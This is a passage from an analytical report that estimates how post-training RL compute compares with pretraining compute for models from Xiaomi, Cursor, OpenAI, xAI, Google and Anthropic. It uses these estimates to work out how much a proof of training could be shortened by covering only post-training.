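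Xiaomi's figures don't cover all of post-training. They leave out a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RL and a round of distillation after it, in which the model learned from several specialised teachers. Xiaomi also trained some of those teachers with RL. Including these stages would raise r by an unknown amount, but counting Xiaomi's mid-training phase as pretraining would lower it.

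RL improved both models substantially even though r was small. Over the 30 steps, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. A proof of RL alone could therefore cover the training that produced these gains with a small fraction of the compute needed to prove the whole run.

### Cursor's claim that post-training exceeded pretraining

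The highest ratios come from Cursor's Composer models, which write code inside its editor. Cursor writes in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (9 February 2026) that it scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1, and that its post-training compute "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". Taken at face value, this means r is above 1 and S is below 2.

If post-training was nearly all RL and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, then Composer 1, with a twentieth of the RL, had an r of about 5% and an S of about 21. Scaling up RL once on the same base would then have removed most of the relative saving.

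Cursor doesn't name the base model in the post. When Composer 1 launched, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Cursor hadn't said in the announcement whether it had started from an existing open model. When asked directly, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the company's focus was on RL post-training, an answer Willison called evasive. Without the base model's size, nobody outside Cursor can convert "more than pretraining" into an amount of compute or check the claim.

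The claim also depends on what Cursor means by compute. Assuming the base took as much pretraining as DeepSeek-V3, matching it would cost about $6 million if Cursor counted GPU-hours, a little over twice what Xiaomi spent on Pro. If Cursor counted FLOP, matching it would take about 11 trillion tokens of RL, at least 100 times as many as Xiaomi used. That would cost about $12 million if RL achieved half the utilisation of pretraining, as the midpoints of Denain and Wu's main ranges imply, but more than $200 million at Xiaomi's actual cost per token.

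The GPU-hour reading is easier to believe, unless the base was small or Cursor's RL was much more efficient than Xiaomi's. It would also mean a much larger S. Equal GPU-hours in both stages give an S of about 3 at those midpoints. If the gap between cost and arithmetic were as wide as it is for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, r would be about 2.5% in FLOP, and S would be about 40. Cursor's sentence is therefore good evidence that post-training had become a major expense for the company, but weak evidence about how much work it would take to prove the post-training.

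Cursor has published more about the base of its next model, Composer 2. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued pretraining it on a mix of data weighted towards code, and then applied large-scale RL. Willison (2026) reproduces a message from Moonshot confirming earlier reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5.

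Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 with the same base and recipe, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor states on its website that 85% of the model's compute "goes into additional training and RL". If the other 15% is Moonshot's work on the base, r is 85/15, or about 5.7, and S is about 1.2.

But "additional training" presumably includes the continued pretraining. Whether that belongs in r depends on where the proof starts. A proof that starts from Kimi K2.5's published weights has to cover everything Cursor did, so the full 85% belongs in r. A proof that starts after the continued pretraining covers less, but only Cursor has the checkpoint it starts from. If, for illustration, the 85% were split evenly between continued pretraining and RL, r for this second proof would be 42.5/57.5, or 0.74, and S would be 2.4.

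Cursor also has a commercial reason to emphasise its own share of the work. The 85% figure appears beside a description of Composer 2.5 as "built on an open base with proprietary intelligence", and customers may wonder what they are paying for if the base is free to download. The figure may still be right, but it is a marketing claim and Cursor has not published the calculation behind it, whereas anyone can recalculate Xiaomi's ratio from its token counts.

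### What separates low ratios from high ones

When pretraining and post-training run on the same network, r depends on the number of tokens in each stage rather than on the size of the base. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as Pro, but its r is lower because Xiaomi pretrained it on 48 trillion tokens, compared with 30 trillion for Pro, and gave both about the same amount of RL. A small model has a high r only if its developer pretrained it briefly or gave it an unusually long RL run.

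Longer rollouts raise r, but between DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Xiaomi's Pro, growth in pretraining offset the growth in RL. Xiaomi used about 750,000 rollouts for Pro, a seventh as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but each was at least ten times as long, and together they totaled 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens. R1-Zero's r, 0.2% to 0.5%, was still about the same as Pro's because Xiaomi had also pretrained its base model on twice as many tokens as DeepSeek.

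Pro would need about 22 trillion tokens of RL, 200 to 280 times as many as it had, for r to reach 1 in FLOP. Xiaomi would need to spend only about six times as much on RL as it did to match the estimated dollar cost of pretraining. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it spends more on RL than on pretraining long before the two stages use the same number of FLOP.

Distillation keeps r low by moving the compute-intensive exploration to another model. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from another developer, on 77 billion tokens generated by MiMo, which had already been through RL. This took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, between a ninth and a sixth of the compute used for Pro's RL. Distillation produced most of the small model's improvement on two tests. Its score on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, rose from 5.0 to 30.3 with distillation, and further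 RL added 2.8 points. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, distillation added 12.6 points and RL another 3.

A developer can also distil from its own models, as DeepSeek did for R1, and some of its RL is then outside the chain of weights that leads to the release. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding, with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. The developers then train a single model to imitate the experts. This model writes its own answers, and each expert computes the probability it would have given each token. If one expert of the same size scores each answer, the imitation training takes about 10 FLOP per parameter per token, the same as RL with a grader of that size.

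A proof of that last stage would not cover the experts' RL. To cover it, a verifier would have to count every expert's run, so four experts with an r of 1% each would add 4%.

Post-training that starts from somebody else's base model can be very large or very small relative to pretraining. *Glasseek* (2026), an agent for in-depth web searches, also started from Qwen3.5-9B. It used 240 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 (86% of the total) for RL, with only 12,800 rollouts. Even if the chips had matched an H100 running at full speed, that would be at most 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining a model with 9 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, would take 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put r at no more than 1.2%.

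Cursor also started from another company's base model and reports the highest ratios. A company that doesn't have to pay for pretraining can put its whole training budget into later stages, so its r depends on how that budget compares with the original developer's. For such a company, S also compares post-training with earlier training that it couldn't prove. Cursor can download Kimi K2.5's weights, but it would need Moonshot's training data and records to prove how Moonshot produced them.

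## What can be inferred about closed frontier models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI keep the weights of their leading models private. None of the company statements discussed below gives post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute in FLOP, so r has to be inferred from a chart with an ambiguous axis, an executive's remark, a launch post and several outside estimates. These sources suggest S was in the dozens or hundreds for most reasoning models of early 2025, and between 1.5 and 12 for Grok 4 and GPT-5, released that summer.

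| Model | What was said | What it leaves open | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Ten times o1's training compute | How much o1 used | 0.16–16%, if o1 was like DeepSeek-R1 | 7–630 |
| Models of early 2025 | RL spending of $0.1–1 million | Whether the sums are real | 0.17–1.7% | 60–600 |
| Grok 4 | RL "at pretraining scale" | The unit | 9–100% | 2–12 |
| GPT-5 | Less total compute than GPT-4.5 (outside estimate) | The size of either stage | 10–200% | 1.5–11 |
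| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Post-training under 5% of pretraining (outside estimate) | How the analysts know | under 5% | over 21 |

All values of S again assume k = 1.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI presented o1's successor, o3, it plotted both models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. The final version of o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters didn't say what kind of compute the axis measured.

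Epoch AI argues that the graph's compute axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the graph scored around 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. Frontier models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model with so little total compute would have scored close to zero. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI tested o1 at intervals during RL.

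If the two models had equally large base models, r rose tenfold from o1 to o3, and S − 1, which equals 1/(kr), fell tenfold. S could have fallen from 1,001 to 101, from 101 to 11, or from 6 to 1.5, depending on how much RL o1 had. Working out S for o3 also requires o1's RL compute and the size of the base model, which the graph does not show.

Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1 to estimate its RL compute, because the two models had very similar benchmark scores. It estimated at the time that R1's RL took 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The obvious candidate for the base model is GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. These figures give an r of 1.6% for o1 and 16% for o3, so S falls from 64 for o1 to 7 for o3.

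But according to DeepSeek's later disclosures, R1-Zero's post-training used as little as 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If o1 used that amount, r was 0.016% for o1 and 0.16% for o3, and S was about 630 for o3.

OpenAI could have used far more RL than DeepSeek did, so 16% isn't an upper limit. In 2025, Epoch AI thought o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. It based this on two published models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it believed had each used more than 10²³ FLOP on RL. The recalculated figures for both are 10²³ FLOP or below, so there is now little public evidence that o3's RL stage was large.

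### Amodei's remark about spending

In a January 2025 essay, written after the release of o1 and R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on RL was "small for all players". He said that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to scale it up to "hundreds of millions and billions".

Epoch AI, which quotes the passage, can't tell whether the two small sums refer to particular models or are only illustrative. Amodei was presumably also guessing about other companies. But he knew what Anthropic was spending, so his remark at least shows that its RL stage cost far less than pretraining.

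Estimating r requires a cost for pretraining. According to Epoch AI, Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, an RL stage costing $0.1 million to $1 million is 0.3% to 3.3% of that in dollars. At the midpoints used earlier, RL performs about half as many FLOP per GPU-hour as pretraining, so r in FLOP is 0.17% to 1.7%, and S is between 60 and 600.

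The second half of the remark is a forecast, and it is consistent with a wide range of ratios. If a developer spends $200 million on RL and the same amount on pretraining, r is 0.5 in FLOP and S is 3. If pretraining costs $1 billion instead, r is 0.1 and S is 11. Amodei also didn't say whether the hundreds of millions would cover only final runs. If they also cover experiments and other research, which made up most of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 according to Denain and Wu, r would be lower and S higher.

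### Grok 4

xAI's claims about Grok 4 come closest to giving a ratio of RL to pretraining compute. In *Grok 4* (2025), the July post that announced the model, xAI writes that it used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale", and that the run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". Read literally, the opening slide of the launch livestream showed Grok 4 with as much RL compute as pretraining compute, and with the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3. A week later, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

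These are three versions of one company's account of its own product, so their agreement adds little. They also support different values of S:

| Reading | r | S |
|---|---|---|
| Equal FLOP in both stages | 100% | 2 |
| Equal GPU-hours, with RL at half the utilisation of pretraining | 50% | 3 |
| Equal GPU-hours, with RL at a fifth of the utilisation | 20% | 6 |
| Ten times Grok 3's RL, if that was 1% of pretraining | 10% | 11 |
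| The same cluster, for an unstated time | unknown | unknown |

The second and third rows are the most natural readings of the slide, because companies schedule and pay for chips by the hour. It is harder to say how far RL's utilisation falls short of pretraining's. One clue is xAI's pricing for Grok 4, which was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading input uses the chips much as pretraining does, so the prices suggest that generation does about a fifth as much arithmetic per GPU-hour.

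That would put S at 6 if RL consisted only of generation. But most of the arithmetic in RL comes from training on the answers, which can run about as efficiently as pretraining. If one unit of chip time is the time pretraining takes to do 1 FLOP per parameter, generating a token takes 10 units (2 FLOP per parameter at 5 units each) and training on it takes 6 units (6 FLOP per parameter at 1 unit each). RL therefore does 8 FLOP per parameter in 16 units, half as much arithmetic per hour as pretraining, which makes r 50% and S 3. S would be higher if chips sat idle while waiting for slow answers, as they evidently did at Xiaomi.

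Estimating S for Grok 4 from the reported tenfold increase in RL compute requires knowing how Grok 3's RL compute compared with its pretraining compute. If Grok 3's RL took 1% as much compute as pretraining, S for Grok 4 is 11, and if it took 10%, S is 2. The slide implies 10%, because it shows ten times Grok 3's RL as equal to Grok 3's pretraining. This holds whether the slide measures compute in FLOP or GPU-hours.

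xAI also says that better infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient, and it is unclear whether the tenfold figure includes this gain. This matters because the work of proving depends on the arithmetic actually done. If the figure does include the gain, the chips did only about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as before. The more natural reading of the post is that greater efficiency made it possible to use more compute.

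Outside estimates don't settle the question. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It scaled these figures up from Grok 3 using public statements from xAI that it describes as "often vague", and it gives no breakdown by stage. If half of the hours went to RL, 200,000 GPUs would have spent about 26 days on it. Both 26 days and a week are plausible lengths for an RL run.

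Grok 4's RL compute can't be estimated reliably by subtracting its pretraining compute from its total, because both figures are large and uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. If both models had the same pretraining and nearly all of Grok 3's total was pretraining, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP remain for RL, which makes r about 9% and S about 12. But another reasonable estimate of Grok 3's pretraining, based on 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation, is 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Subtracting that from Grok 4's total leaves 1.9 × 10²⁶ for RL, which makes r about 60% and S about 2.6.

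Based on the slide, S for Grok 4 was probably closer to 3 than to 12, assuming xAI was counting GPU-hours and its RL ran reasonably efficiently. At S = 3, proving only post-training would have taken about a third of the work of proving everything. Even on the least favourable reading, equal FLOP, it would have taken half.

### GPT-5

OpenAI appears to have raised r partly by pretraining less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

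According to Epoch AI, most language models had about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training until around September 2024. New reasoning methods then allowed developers to cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. For example, Epoch AI compares a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train with one that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

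Measured in dollars, r rises from 1% to 10% and S falls from 101 to 11 because there is less pretraining to prove, while spending on post-training stays the same.

GPT-5 probably had more post-training than the illustration assumes. Epoch AI believes OpenAI scaled post-training on the smaller model as far as it could. Going further would have taken more experiments, high-quality data or time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially in coding. So 10% is a sensible lower figure for r.

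The claim that GPT-5 used less total compute than GPT-4.5 gives an upper bound on GPT-5's post-training compute. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o's base, its post-training used at most the difference, 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so r is at most 68% and S is at least 2.5.

Epoch AI rates both totals as low-precision, however. It inferred GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested that method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The $200 million in its illustration would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP at the rate it used for DeepSeek-V3, well above its figure for GPT-4.5. With that higher total, r could be as much as 160% and S as low as 1.6.

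Given errors of this size, a reasonable working range for GPT-5 is an r of 10% to 200%, which corresponds to an S of 11 down to 1.5. Proving only post-training avoids 91% of the full proving cost at the low end of r and 33% at the high end. One more number from OpenAI, such as the ratio of tokens generated in RL to tokens used in pretraining, would narrow the range.

OpenAI's growing budget doesn't narrow the estimate. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025. Those figures include experiments as well as final training runs, so GPT-5's final run could have been smaller than GPT-4.5's while spending on experiments grew.

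### Did OpenAI's models share one base?

The ceiling for GPT-5 depends on its base model. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base. They attribute 18 months of progress at OpenAI solely to post-training and more RL compute.

They state this without a source, and the other evidence is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which could be GPT-4o itself or a newer model. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4.5, which fits the claim but would equally fit a new base model of about GPT-4o's size.

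Models described as sharing "the same base" may also not have started from identical weights. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI gathers data from its various training programmes and feeds it back into mid-training. If so, a later model may have started from a version of GPT-4o's weights that had already been trained a good deal further. A verifier would have to count that extra training as either pretraining or post-training, and could use one pretraining proof for every model only if they all started from exactly the same checkpoint.

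If several models were post-trained from one base, they would share its pretraining compute. Suppose three such models have an r of 1%, 10% and 100%. Taken separately, their values of S are 101, 11 and 2. Proving the pretraining run and all three post-training runs takes 2.11 times as much computation as proving the pretraining run alone, and proving only the post-training runs takes 1.11 times as much, so S for the whole family is 2.11/1.11, or about 1.9. With three separate bases of the same size, it would be about 3.7. A developer therefore gains less by leaving pretraining out of the proof when its models share a base.

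Kourabi and Patel also think that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely under 5% of pretraining compute at launch, which puts S above 21. Google has since scaled up post-training for Gemini 3, but Kourabi and Patel still consider it small compared with that of other leading developers. They put Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5%. They don't explain how they arrived at either percentage or say whether it refers to FLOP or chip time. If they mean chip time, r would be smaller and S higher, because RL has lower utilisation.

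The gap between these figures and those for Grok 4 suggests that developers made quite different choices in 2025. An average across frontier models would hide these differences, so anyone planning a proof needs figures for the particular model.

### Company accounts and data contracts

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document for a US share offering, on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The filing gives outsiders their best view yet of what a frontier developer spends on computing, but r can't be calculated from it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. All of Anthropic's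 work draws on one pool of compute, and the company doesn't say how it divides that pool.

Even a good estimate of the cost of final runs wouldn't narrow the range for S much. If Anthropic spent a tenth of the $5.93 billion on them, the same share as OpenAI in 2024, they would have cost about $590 million. Given RL's lower utilisation, S would be about 23 if $540 million of that went to pretraining and $50 million to RL, and about 3 if the two were split evenly. The money may also have paid for several models.

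A developer could let an outsider confirm the ratio without publishing the totals behind it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed the section on risks from automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A similar review could check a stated range for r against the developer's training logs.

Figures from companies that supply training data are a poor substitute. Scale AI sells data and RL environments, the simulated websites and software in which a model practises tasks. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Chetan Rane, the company's head of product for agents and RL environments, says more than half of its training work involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That share of Scale AI's work does not show that r is now above 1.

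But Rane was describing Scale's workload, which leaves out most pretraining because developers take most of that text from the internet. Scale's RL share would rise if its customers switched from ordering written example answers to ordering RL environments, even with no change in their total post-training compute. Kourabi and Patel write that several AI developers mostly stopped hiring Scale after its deal with Meta, so its orders may not be typical of the industry.

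The price of an environment also doesn't indicate how much compute a developer will use in it. A copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and the buyer can reuse it for later models. If one developer ran 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens in it and another ran 100,000 rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the second would use at least 1,000 times as much compute on a model of the same size, though both paid the same price.

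## Whether post-training's share will keep rising

A proof system takes years to build, so anyone planning one must estimate r for models that don't exist yet. There are arguments that r will rise, level off or fall. For developers that already do a lot of RL, these arguments imply values of S between about 1 and 11, mostly between 2 and 5. The evidence for each argument is weak, but none supports planning for an S of 100 at these companies.

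| If this is right | r | S |
|---|---|---|
| The best share for RL keeps growing with the budget | 25–150% | 1.7–5 |
| RL gains less than pretraining from each tenfold increase | 33–67% | 2.5–4 |
| The stages reach equal size, then grow together | 100% | 2 |
| The stages reach equal size, then only RL grows | 700% after a year | 1.1 |
| Developers spend equally on pretraining and RL | 30–63% | 2.6–4.3 |
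| The stages reach equal size, then only pretraining grows, by a factor of ten | 10% | 11 |

All values assume k = 1.

### The best split in small chess models

Finding the best way to divide a training budget between pretraining and RL requires training many models with different splits, which is far too expensive at commercial scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the question in chess instead. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning (lists of ways the game might continue), and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

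One study ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. For each total compute budget, it identified the combination of pretraining and RL that solved the most puzzles on the first attempt. With small budgets, the best choice was nearly all pretraining, because RL achieves little when a model rarely finds a correct answer to reward. With larger budgets, extra pretraining helped less and the best share for RL grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32% of total compute. When k = 1, S is 1 divided by post-training's share, so S fell from 20 to about 3.

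To predict the results of combinations they hadn't trained, Shen and colleagues fitted a joint scaling law:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The slope, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with T and, less strongly, with N. Better pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and increases the gain from further RL.

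They combined this law with a standard formula that predicts loss from N and T, and searched budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, which lowers S from 5 to 3.6.

The pretraining fit for the chess models implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.63, so growing from 50 million to 680 million parameters takes about 60 times the compute. RL's share rises by 8 percentage points over that range, or 4 to 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Grok 4, a commercial model, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five to seven orders of magnitude more than the chess models. As a rough extrapolation, extending the trend that far would give RL 50% to 60% of total compute, and an S of 2 to 1.7.

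That figure is unreliable because the law has no ceiling. Under it, every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score, but no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues treat the law as a local trend that applies only while scores are well below their limit.

Chess also differs from language in ways that could favour RL. Loss falls much faster with extra pretraining data in chess (the fitted exponent is 0.68, against about 0.28 for language). Pretraining may therefore achieve most of its possible gains sooner, after which RL would be the better use of compute. Chess puzzles can also be graded exactly, and solving them takes no knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues warn that the trend may differ above 1 billion parameters.

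The best split also depends on how success is measured. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL added little for the larger ones, and more pretraining was often the better choice. A developer that cares most about the range of problems its model can solve at all might choose a lower r.

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, and again found that better pretraining led to faster improvement during RL and higher scores after it. This is early evidence that the structure of the law carries over to language, though its numbers, including the best share for RL, may not.

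### Diminishing returns to RL

The chess law is a straight-line approximation to part of an S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues had used for RL on language models. Their curve does have a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after RL compute C, R₀ is its starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run with ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 percentage points, bringing it to 99%.

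Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems that a program could grade. They compared methods in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, tested the best combination in runs of 16,000, and finished with a run of 100,000. A curve fitted to the first half of that final run closely predicted the second half.

In the comparison of RL recipes, the combined recipe had the highest fitted ceiling, at 61% of problems solved. Some apparently minor choices changed the ceiling a lot. Using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and the choice of loss function also affected it. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

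A ceiling limits how much RL is worth doing with a given model, recipe and set of problems. It doesn't put a fixed limit on r, because a developer can add new kinds of task, improve the recipe or start from a better base model. In the chess experiments with the 20-million-parameter model, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling, so a developer whose RL has levelled off may have good reason to do more pretraining.

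The curve is also untested at the ratios that matter most here. The 100,000-hour run lasted 7,400 steps. Even if its batches were 2.5 times the study's standard 768 answers and every sequence reached the 16,384-token limit, the run would total about 230 billion tokens. Assuming the model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, r would be about 2%.

For larger amounts of RL, the best public evidence is a few OpenAI charts. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses them to argue that RL yields little for the compute it takes. When OpenAI gave o1 100 times as much compute to answer each question, its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 during training fits this estimate: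 scores rose from about 26% to 88% as RL increased 10,000-fold.

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimates that an equal gain from RL would take about a million times as much RL compute. He calls this an educated guess, based on earlier research into trading training compute for inference compute.

RL was still a bargain while it was a tiny part of the total, because multiplying a small number by ten barely changes the bill:

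| Tenfold increase in RL | Increase in total training compute | Change in S |
|---|---|---|
| r from 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | 101 to 11 |
| r from 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 11 to 2 |
| r from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 2 to 1.1 |

Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, but were probably close. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases in RL became too expensive. On this view, most of the fall in S comes early and takes little compute, while pushing S much below 2 takes a great deal of compute for a modest gain.

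If the gains from the two stages are logarithmic and add together, his estimates also imply a best value of r. A developer should divide compute in proportion to what each stage gains from a tenfold increase. A GPT-sized step takes two tenfold increases in pretraining or six in RL, so pretraining should get three times as much compute as RL, whatever the budget, which makes r 33% and S 4.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on RL scaling is too thin for strong conclusions. Ord had estimated slopes from a few points on charts that leave out details outsiders would need. Better methods can also make RL much more productive. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, their recipe improved at more than twice the rate of GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used for R1, though the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI added that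 OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the cost.

Even if better methods doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, the best r would rise only to 67% and S would fall only to 2.5. The comparison with pretraining is the weaker part of the calculation because it combines estimates from different models and kinds of task. Ord's estimate for RL is also based almost entirely on one company's models, and mostly on one mathematics competition.

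### Budget limits and equal spending

Even if RL kept improving models, developers couldn't keep increasing RL compute tenfold every few months. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that, at the pace suggested by the jump from o1 to o3, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only about as fast as total training compute, which was increasing roughly fourfold a year.

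This argument implies a limit on the growth of RL, but it doesn't determine r. Suppose pretraining and RL each use one unit of compute, and the total then grows fourfold in a year, from two units to eight. If both stages grow fourfold, r stays at 100% and S at 2. If pretraining stays at one unit, RL uses the other seven, so r is 700% and S is about 1.1. S settles at 2 only if developers keep increasing pretraining compute as well.

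RL compute could also stop growing before post-training uses as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI warned that developers might run out of suitable problems, or might need so many experiments to choose them that the research would cost more than the final training run. In September 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had an r of only about 0.4%, so the trend Epoch AI described has not reached every developer.

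Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and previously worked on chip design at Google, gave a reason on the Dwarkesh Podcast to expect spending on pretraining, RL and inference to balance. A developer can trade spending on one against spending on the others, and the total is often lowest when costs that trade off this way are about equal. Pope therefore estimated a third for each. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that half for all training and half for inference would be just as natural. Pretraining and RL would still be equal to each other, so r would be the same under either split.

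Pope made several assumptions:

- RL takes 2 to 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, depending on how many rollouts the developer trains on.
- Chips do RL and inference at about 30% of the efficiency of pretraining.
- A model serves about 50 million tokens per second for two months before its successor replaces it.

Pope used the last assumption to estimate how much training a model should get in total, so it doesn't directly affect r. The efficiency figure affects r much more. If all of RL runs at 30% of pretraining's efficiency, equal spending gives an r of 30% and an S of 4.3. If only generation runs at 30% and training on the rollouts runs at full efficiency, r is 63% and S is 2.6. At Xiaomi's apparent efficiency, S would be about 40.

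Pope called his reasoning a heuristic and said he didn't have the developers' data on the returns to more RL or more pretraining. Those returns determine whether splitting compute equally between the two is a good choice. If Ord's estimates are right, a developer that split its compute equally would get better results by moving some back to pretraining.

### Signs of renewed pretraining

There is some evidence that OpenAI has done this. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well its base models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures this by log-perplexity, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, and 0.76 to 47%.

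OpenAI tests its models on code from its internal codebase, which it keeps out of their training data. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. Scores then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large gain by GPT-6.2 and a further one for an unreleased model.

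The flat stretch fits the view that OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training, which would have raised r. The later improvement could mean that pretraining compute is growing again. If r had reached 100% and OpenAI then increased pretraining tenfold without adding RL, r would fall to 10% and S would rise to 11.

But perplexity doesn't measure compute, since better data or a better training method can lower it with no extra FLOP. Training on more code would also help on this particular test. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, but OpenAI may have used different amounts of pretraining compute for them. OpenAI attributes the improvement in 2026 mostly to "long term research and compute investments", without separating the two. If the improvement came entirely from research, r needn't have changed.

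The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity, a concern Mowshowitz attributes to Ord. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that the amount of test data is small.

The chart also may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's score would worsen from 0.91 to about 0.96. That is more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so models could have improved in the years when the chart looks flat. This would not explain the improvement in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer or the test again.

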